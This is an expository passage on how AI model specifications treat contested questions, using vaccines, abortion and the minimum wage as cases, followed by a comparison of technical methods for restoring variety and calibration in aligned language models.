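The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks for something close to Overton pluralism by default. In addition to following separate rules for factual and moral questions, the assistant should describe significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each position, and give each view attention according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI counts emphasizing views selectively, omitting them, and refusing to discuss controversial topics as ways of steering users, and the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

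In one example, a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The approved reply gives the revenue and fairness arguments for an increase, then the risk that higher taxes will harm investment and drive capital out of the country, and ends by naming the goals that a decision has to balance. It does not estimate any of these effects, which makes it fair to both sides but as general as the supporting arguments in Kim and colleagues' essays.

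How widely a view is accepted may not match how strong the evidence for it is, and the rule doesn't rank the two. If space were divided by acceptance alone, a 400-word reply to the inequality question would give 220 words to the minimum wage, 80 to education, 60 to basic income and 40 to lower taxes. Forty words may be too few for the strongest argument for any policy. Dividing the space by evidence could produce quite different word counts, and economists would disagree about them.

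OpenAI also lets users and developers change the assistant's default of neutrality. The assistant may write a persuasive speech for a political candidate, but it must not tailor political persuasion to a particular person or demographic group. In ChatGPT, it should not let third parties introduce biases that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

The company reasons that an assistant should help humanity and not shape it, but concedes that neutrality on some moral questions will offend people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

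Anthropic likewise asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no consensus. *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training and that Claude uses it to produce training data. A rule about balance can therefore shape the examples that later models imitate. If those examples are alike, the models may learn one standard form of balance.

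Under these rules, a model gives an overview by default and presents a particular view when a user requests it. None of the rules calls for taking different sides with different users so that the model's answers overall match the spread of opinion in a survey.

### Vaccines and autism

The answer to "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" is no. A model that answered in proportion to public opinion would misinform some parents deciding whether to vaccinate, and an overview that included every view with 10 percent support could do the same. Narrowing the range of answers is justified here, and the ideal model would give the same conclusion every time.

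That doesn't require identical replies. The model can explain to a worried parent why the belief spread and how researchers tested it. A reply creates false balance when it presents an answer as more credible than the evidence makes it, for instance by giving "experts" and "critics" equal space and no verdict, but not when it merely reports that some people hold the belief. As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, but they note that models have difficulty doing this well.

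Steering also needs a limit. A novelist can reasonably ask for a character who distrusts vaccines, but a parent who says "I distrust vaccines, so answer accordingly" should get the same facts as anyone else. Requests like the parent's often contain false or unsupported premises. An August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* clarifies how assistants should handle such premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

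A model should narrow its range of answers only on the factual claim. Whether a state should make vaccination compulsory depends partly on how much weight people give to liberty and to the protection of others. A model that treated every question about vaccines as settled would suppress a real disagreement.

### Abortion

The question "Should abortion be legal?" has no agreed correct answer, so a model that always answered yes, or always no, would give less varied answers without becoming more accurate. A model that gave each answer as often as people hold it would be little better for the person asking. It might tell one person facing an unwanted pregnancy that abortion is wrong and tell the next person in the same situation that it isn't.

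An overview suits the abortion question better, but it should cover more than two positions. Some people would allow abortion at any stage, some up to a certain point in pregnancy, some only in cases such as rape or danger to the woman's life, and some never. A reply that recommended the middle of this range would take a position, just as the models did on cleanliness. After reading the overview, a user could ask for more detail on the reasoning of a particular religious or philosophical tradition.

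OpenAI's exception for fundamental violations of human rights can't settle how a model should answer questions about abortion, because each side believes the other would violate a fundamental right. Opponents appeal to a right to life, and supporters to a woman's right over her own body. A developer would have to choose between these claims before applying the exception. The model should still answer factual questions consistently, such as what the law in a given place permits or how risky a procedure is.

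When a question depends on values that evidence alone can't rank, giving each position equal space isn't the false balance it would be on a question about vaccines. But it can still mislead readers about public opinion. If 2 percent of people hold a view, a reply can explain it at length as long as readers aren't led to think that half the country agrees with it.

### The minimum wage and employment

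Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is an open question. Suppose a careful reading of the evidence gives a 70 percent chance that a particular increase would eliminate few jobs. A model that always answers "few jobs" leaves out the 30 percent chance that the increase would eliminate many. A model that answers "few jobs" to 70 percent of users and "many jobs" to the rest doesn't tell any of them about the uncertainty. Giving the two answers equal weight would be false balance, though a milder case than with vaccines.

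The best reply would give every user the same estimate of about 70 percent, the main reasons on each side, and the conditions that could change the answer, such as the size of the increase. Its conclusion would hardly vary between samples, which would be justified because each reply would state the uncertainty. As the evidence improved, the estimate would change, and the weaker answer would deserve less space even if it remained popular.

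Whether the minimum wage *should* rise also depends on values. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the first version of the rules, criticizes vague two-sidedness and proposes that models separate factual claims from value judgements. A model could then say that the increase looks attractive to someone who cares most about the pay of workers who keep their jobs, and less so to someone who cares most about people who might not find work. Dhingra similarly argues that when a patient asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should be consistent about doses and drug interactions but offer a range of treatments.

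## Ways to restore variety and calibration

A developer can try to undo the narrowing without further training by changing the sampling method, the prompt, or how much of the base model remains in the weights. The developer can also train the model again with an objective that doesn't favour one answer so strongly. Some of these methods are meant to make answers more varied, some to make the mix of answers match a population's, and some to make the model's confidence track its accuracy.

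### Temperature scaling

The easiest fix is to change only the temperature. The developer takes some questions with known right outputs, finds the temperature that brings the model's probabilities closest to those outputs on average, and uses that temperature from then on.

For the concentrated model in the running example, a temperature of 4.4 lowers the probability of A from 99 to 55 percent and raises that of each other policy to 15 percent. The total variation (TV) distance from the survey falls from 0.44 to 0.05. Temperature can't remove the remaining error because the model gave B, C and D equal probabilities, which stay equal at every temperature.

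Temperature also cannot change how the answers rank by probability. The model that reverses the survey's shares gives A the least probability, so no temperature can raise A above 25 percent. The model's distance from the survey therefore never falls below 0.30, the distance between an even split and the survey.

Jo tested temperature scaling on OpinionQA with the assistant version of Llama 3.2 1B. The best single temperature reduced the mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the public's answer to every question. Most of the remaining distance must come from the model ranking answers in the wrong order and from distributions that changing the temperature cannot fit.

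Temperature scaling can also correct overconfidence on factual questions. Hu and colleagues, who compared calibration before and after alignment, point out that it leaves accuracy unchanged but needs a labelled set of questions for each task. It doesn't help with open-ended text.

Raising the sampling temperature harms longer replies. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO and tested it on school mathematics problems. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 cut its single-attempt accuracy on the easy problems from 34 to 16 percent.

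### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, the method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, changes only the prompt. It asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. If the model states s(a) for answer a, software can draw one answer with probability

p(a) = s(a) / Σ s(b).

The concentrated model might list 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent for the four policies. Choosing answers at random in those proportions would reproduce the survey results, although sampling answers directly from the model would not. The random choice has to happen outside the model, because models are poor at choosing randomly.

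The result can only be as good as the stated probabilities. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's were fairly good on opinion surveys, with a TV distance of 0.23. A small model may do much worse. When Arabi and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on distributions such as the highest of several die rolls, verbalized sampling reduced the median excess TV only from 0.589 to 0.518. The probabilities the model listed had a median distance of 0.71 from the target, so they were no better than its draws.

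Other prompts are meant to make the model's own draws more random. String Seed of Thought has the model start from a random string. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a training method discussed below, asked Qwen3 8B a hundred times to name a shade of blue. The model gave 18 different shades with the ordinary prompt and 16 when it started from a random string.

### Merging the base and aligned models

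A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Since an aligned model starts out as a copy of its base model, a developer can blend the two:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_aligned,

where θ stands for the weights and λ is the share taken from the aligned model. Merging requires no training and can run without specialized chips. Hu and colleagues mainly used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and found similar results with other variants.

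The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro is the set of exam questions on which alignment had sharply raised the expected calibration error (ECE). IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. ToxiGen measures how well a model avoids toxic text, so a higher score means safer output.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
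| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal blend answers more exam questions correctly than either original model and has half the aligned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between alignment and calibration is not strict, which holds for exam questions. But the equal blend follows far fewer instructions than the aligned model. At λ = 0.9, the blend follows nearly as many instructions as the aligned model, but most of the calibration error remains and the safety score is 28 points lower.

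Llama 3.1 8B had a better result on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. At λ = 0.9, its ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074 and its accuracy stayed at about 51 percent. However, the safety tests covered only Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Hu and colleagues warn that any merged model needs thorough safety testing. They also argue that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public, and that no merged model is less safe than its base. Their figures don't quite support the last claim. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base model's 60.3. On a test of hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma merges scored one to three points higher than the base model, which is worse. These differences may be noise, but the results don't guarantee that a merged model will be at least as safe as its base. A public base model is also a low safety standard for an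 assistant that millions of people use.

Merging also improved predictions of human answers. On SimBench, where predicting an even split scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the aligned one. The 2.2-point gain over the aligned model may be partly luck, because the best merge is the highest scorer of several. On a selection of NoveltyBench prompts, merges of Gemma 3 12B gave more distinct replies than the aligned model and more useful ones than the base model.

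Merging requires access to both sets of weights, so outsiders can merge open models but not GPT or Claude.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on the survey itself can correct the order of the answers, which temperature cannot. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B to minimize

L = −Σ Σ h(a | x) ln p(a | x),

where the sums run over questions x and answers a, and h(a | x) is the share of people who gave that answer. This is the expected log loss, so it is lowest when the model's shares equal the public's.

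Jo trained on 70 percent of the OpinionQA questions and held back 15 percent for the final test. The mean Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on the test questions. The model therefore came almost as close to the public on new questions, whose answers it had not seen, as it would have with the best temperature for each question.

In another experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on others. Training on almost any topic improved the match on every other topic. The largest gains were between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions. Jo concludes that generalization depends on how closely the topics are related. But part of the gain could come from the model learning to spread its answers more widely, which would improve the match on most surveys, just as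 a single higher temperature did.

After this training, the model answered fewer questions correctly in most of the 15 subjects that Jo shows from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its answers there became less certain. Jo suggests that training on the answer letters of opinion questions disrupted how the model used answer letters in other questions.

Jo sampled 100 free-text replies from the modified model to each of eight prompts, including prompts about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no discernible difference from the original model. A model can thus match the public on multiple-choice questions and still give users the same narrow free-text replies as before. A developer who wants varied opinions in conversation would need to train the model on conversational answers.

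Jo also trained a copy of the model to match the variety of short written answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said in a survey. The average total variation distance on new questions fell from 0.74 to 0.67. General knowledge improved this time, but creative writing got worse. The model stopped about a third of its short stories too early and often told the setup of a joke without the punchline, probably because it had learned to end its replies after a few words. Its stories also became less varied, with more of them about a girl in a village.

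Skobelev and colleagues had compared four assistants with people on three surveys and found that most of the assistants repeated themselves too often. They then fine-tuned the assistants on individual people's answers to the same surveys. With enough of this data, the chance that two of an assistant's answers matched came close to the human figure for all four assistants on all three surveys. On programming problems, where some assistants had varied too much, training raised their match rate towards the human figure and lowered it for those that had varied too little.

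They also prove a limit on how far the rate of repetition can be wrong:

|Σ p(a)² − Σ h(a)²| ≤ √KL(h‖p),

where KL(h‖p) is the amount by which the model's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value. If training brings that excess below 0.01, the chance that two answers match must be within 0.1 of the human figure. The bound is of no use for the concentrated model, whose excess of 1.40 gives a limit above 1.

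A model can repeat itself exactly as often as people do and still match their answers poorly, as the model that reverses the survey's shares does.

### Giving entropy its own weight

Soft Preference Learning, the repair proposed by Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty of preference training into its two parts and gives the entropy H(π) its own weight α:

J = Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π) + β Σ π(a) ln π_ref(a).

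Setting α equal to β restores the standard objective. With two replies, the odds in the optimal model are

π(a) / π(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α),

where p is the share of raters who prefer reply a. The entropy weight alone now determines how strongly training enlarges a majority. Slocum and colleagues also give a version that works like DPO and needs no reward model.

The table applies the formula to an 80/20 split among raters with β = 0.1. It shows how often the optimal model gives the majority's reply when the reference model gives both replies equally often, and when the reference model gives the minority's reply 90 percent of the time.

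| Entropy weight α | Even reference | Reference favours the minority's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 91% |
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |

At α = 1, the power 1/α is also 1, so the raters' odds stay at 4 to 1, and an even reference model gives exactly 80/20. A larger α understates the majority's share. If the reference model leans one way, α = 1 gives only roughly the right shares, but the error is small here because the power β/α reduces the lean to its tenth root.

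That exponent also weakens how strongly the reference model favors good writing. Suppose the reference model assigns a fluent reply a million times the probability of a garbled one. Raised to the power 0.1, those odds shrink to about 4 to 1, so keeping garbled text out depends mostly on the reward. This may be why quality suffers when the entropy weight is high.

If β is fixed, raising α has the same effect on the optimal model as applying a temperature of α/β to whole replies instead of single tokens. This keeps replies in the same order of probability, whereas ordinary temperature can change the order. Suppose a model begins 60 percent of its replies with word A and 40 percent with word B. After A, it continues in one way 70 percent of the time and in another way 30 percent of the time. After B, it always continues in the same way. The three complete replies have probabilities of 42, 18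 and 40 percent. An ordinary temperature of 2 changes these to 33, 22 and 45 percent, so the third reply becomes the most likely. The same temperature applied to whole replies gives 38, 25 and 37 percent, so the first reply is still the most likely.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and compared each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. The new method offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature for all nine pairs. It was best for six of the nine when they combined DPO with top-p, top-k or min-p cutoffs. Quality fell as the entropy weight rose, but the replies never became mostly nonsense.

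In mathematics, the extra variety helped only when the model had many attempts at a difficult problem. The table shows accuracy on school problems after one attempt and after 128, counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
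| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

A user who asks once gets fewer correct answers from the more varied model, which was ten points less accurate on easy problems. Its advantage on hard problems also became uncertain when the researchers added a min-p cutoff to both methods, because DPO then did best on the hard school problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on a harder set.

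Calibration on factual questions improved as well. On two multiple-choice tests, the DPO model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the fine-tuned model it started from. Raising α/β brought the ECE below the fine-tuned model's, with similar accuracy. But the answers on these tests are single letters, so a temperature applied to whole replies has much the same effect as an ordinary temperature applied to each token. According to the paper, ordinary temperature scaling is effective for such questions, so the result does not show that calibration requires a new training method.

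The test closest to contested questions used 60 statements from the Political Compass Test. Each model wrote 32 replies to every statement, and GPT-4o mini rated each reply's stance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). At α/β = 2, the ratings varied more than those of ordinary DPO and about as much as those of DPO at a temperature of 1.4. The replies were more coherent than the high-temperature DPO replies, although a sample about class and nationality still rambles. The test did not compare the stances with any population's views, so it doesn't show whether the model gave each view its proper share.

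The method's best results on stories, political replies and mathematics came from settings that would still leave answers far from proportional, with α/β between 1.1 and 2, or α between 0.11 and 0.2. By the formula, a fully optimized model at those settings would turn an 80/20 split into one where the majority answer has at least 99.9 percent. A 55/45 split would become 73/27 at α = 0.2, compared with 88/12 under DPO. Real training stops short of the optimum, but proportional answers would need a much higher entropy weight, and quality falls as that weight rises.

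### Rewarding the answers a model gives too rarely

Reinforcement learning usually scores each reply separately, but no single reply can match a distribution. Arabi and colleagues solve this problem within GRPO, which samples a group of replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every reply received the group's overall score, none would be above average and the model would learn nothing.

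Their "witness advantage" instead compares how often each answer appears with how often it should. If q(a) is the target share of answer a, a reply that gives this answer earns

A = 2 (q(a) − f(a)),

where f(a) is the share of the other replies in the group with the same answer. The score is positive if the answer is too rare and negative if it is too common.

Suppose the target is the distribution of answers in the income-inequality survey, and a group of 64 replies contains 60 for the minimum wage, two for education and one each for basic income and lower taxes. Each minimum-wage reply scores −0.77, each education reply 0.37, the basic-income reply 0.30 and the tax reply 0.20. Training therefore shifts probability from the minimum wage to the other three answers. As the answers' shares approach their targets, the scores approach zero.

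Leaving the reply being scored out of f(a) prevents a bias towards repetition. Arabi and colleagues prove that the average update then reduces the squared distance Σ (p(a) − q(a))². GRPO's subtraction of the group average reintroduces a slight bias towards common answers, but with groups of 64 this shifts the best solution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

The size of the score matters as well as its sign. If replies received only +1 or −1, an answer with a target of 0.1 percent would keep gaining probability until the model gave it about 1.1 percent of the time. The method can also reward only answers that the model produces. A model that answers "lower taxes" a third of a percent of the time would produce that answer in only about one group in five, and a fully collapsed model might never produce it.

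Arabi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant for about an hour on one graphics processor, using 80 artificial distributions such as biased coins. They tested it on five families of distributions not included in its training.

| Method | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
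| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning with log loss | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Fine-tuning with log loss, the kind of training Jo used, did better than the witness advantage both at matching the training distributions and on familiar families with new settings. Its main drawback was that it damaged the model's other abilities. The witness advantage avoided that damage but left almost two thirds of the error on new families.

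The method worked better on opinions. The researchers trained the model on urns of coloured balls and on national survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA, using prompts that stated the correct share for each colour or answer. On test prompts of the same kinds, training removed 80 to 92 percent of the excess total variation distance (TV), leaving 0.04 or less, whereas the best of four temperatures left 0.25. Training also removed 61 to 72 percent of the excess when the model was tested on the book preferences of demographic groups, a task it was not trained on. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points this time.

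These results mainly show that a model can learn to follow shares it is given. When the researchers removed the shares from the test prompts and the model had to infer them from clues such as the respondent's country, training still cut the error by 56 to 69 percent. They did not test what the model says when a user simply asks for its opinion.

### Fixing the shares of viewpoints

Dierking and colleagues separate two decisions that preference training makes at once: how often the model expresses each viewpoint, and how well it expresses it. A developer chooses the target share q(v) of each viewpoint v, and training maximizes reward while keeping the model's actual shares s(v) near the targets:

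J = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref) − ρ KL(s‖q).

The weight ρ determines how strictly the model must keep to the targets. The optimal shares are a compromise between the targets and the shares s₀(v) that ordinary preference training would produce:

s(v) ∝ s₀(v)^(1−w) · q(v)^w, with w = ρ / (ρ + β).

Within each viewpoint, the optimal model ranks replies exactly as ordinary preference training would, so it can learn to write the best available argument for a basic income without having to argue for it more or less often.

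The penalty must be strong because ordinary training pushes the model so heavily toward the majority's view. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer one viewpoint, the target is also 80/20, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both views equally often. The optimal model then gives the majority's view 99.95 percent of the time with ρ = 0.1, 93 percent with ρ = 1 and 82 percent with ρ = 10. Even a moderate penalty prevents total collapse, however. With ρ = 1, the model gives the minority's view about 6 percent of the time however weak the ordinary KL penalty becomes, whereas standard training would eliminate that view.

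In the practical version, called stance-distribution matching, one language model identifies the prompts that involve a given value dispute, such as individualism against collectivism. A second model rates each reply on a scale between the two sides. The method then pools the ratings from all the relevant prompts and compares their distribution with the target, because estimating the shares for each prompt separately would take many more samples.

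When the prompts are pooled, a model could meet a 50/50 target by always favouring individualism in questions about travel and collectivism in questions about money. Everyone who asked the same question would still receive the same answer. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, because what matters in use is how often each perspective appears across all the relevant prompts. That argument is reasonable for broad values but weaker for a specific dispute such as euthanasia, where balance across other topics would not help a user who hears only one side.

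The evidence is still preliminary. In two experiments with a Llama 3 model, the researchers rewarded one side of one cultural difference and set a target for another. The model came to favour the rewarded side and moved closer to the target. The results also depend on the two judging models and the developer's choice of target.

### Rewarding difference directly

A developer who has no target distribution can simply reward replies for being different. *Forty Shades of Blue* does this with a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles ("You are role 3"), and each reply i earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five:

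d(i) = min (1 − sim(i, j)) / 2, over all j other than i.

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the replies' embeddings. A reply gets the bonus only if a reward model scores it above a threshold, which the method sets using five replies from the original model. Without this check, the model could get the bonus for irrelevant or garbled text. The method also penalizes excessive length and switching to another language.

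After training, Qwen3 8B named 40 different shades of blue in a hundred replies, up from 18. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose. The model is meant to answer in its ordinary way when the prompt names no role. This suits factual questions, but it means users would see more variety only if the software assigned roles.

Rewarding responses for being different works poorly for opinions. The bonus is as large for a view held by 1 percent of people as for one held by 40 percent, and embeddings may barely distinguish an essay for a policy from one against it. The quality check could also exclude unusual views, since reward models tend to score common arguments higher. The experiments covered creative writing and scientific ideas, where these problems matter less.

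### Which target each method restores

The table compares the methods by what researchers measured. A dash means that these experiments did not measure that target.

| Method | Variety | Match with a population | Calibration to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Rises, but long texts break down | Improves a little; order of answers fixed | Improves; accuracy unchanged |
| Verbalized sampling | – | Depends on the stated shares | – |
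| Model merging | Rises | Improves slightly over the aligned model | Improves, at a cost in safety and obedience |
| Survey fine-tuning | Approaches the human level | Improves clearly on new questions | – |
| Soft Preference Learning | Rises; quality falls at high settings | – | Improves on multiple-choice tests |
| Witness advantage | – | Improves greatly when the prompt states the shares | – |
| Stance-distribution matching | – | Moves towards a chosen target, pooled over prompts | – |
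| MoDA | Rises | – | – |

A temperature that calibrates a model on factual questions can still leave its answers to contested questions too concentrated. Suppose the concentrated model also gives its favourite option 99 percent on every four-option factual question, and is right 90 percent of the time. A temperature of 1.7 lowers its confidence to 90 percent, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those questions. On the inequality question, the same temperature leaves the minimum wage at 90 percent, and 35 percent of the answers would still have to change to match the survey.

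A temperature of 4.4 nearly matches the survey, but on the factual questions it lowers the model's confidence to 55 percent, far below its accuracy, and a sampled answer would be right only about half the time. No single temperature works for both kinds of question, so the developer would need to know which kind a user is asking. Survey fine-tuning has a similar problem, because on settled facts it would teach a model the public's mistakes.

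Most of these methods do little for a user who asks once and reads one answer. Verbalized sampling is an exception if the software shows the whole list, because the user would then see all four policies and an estimate of the support for each. The MoDA paper suggests a similar approach, in which another model combines the replies from all the roles into a final answer.
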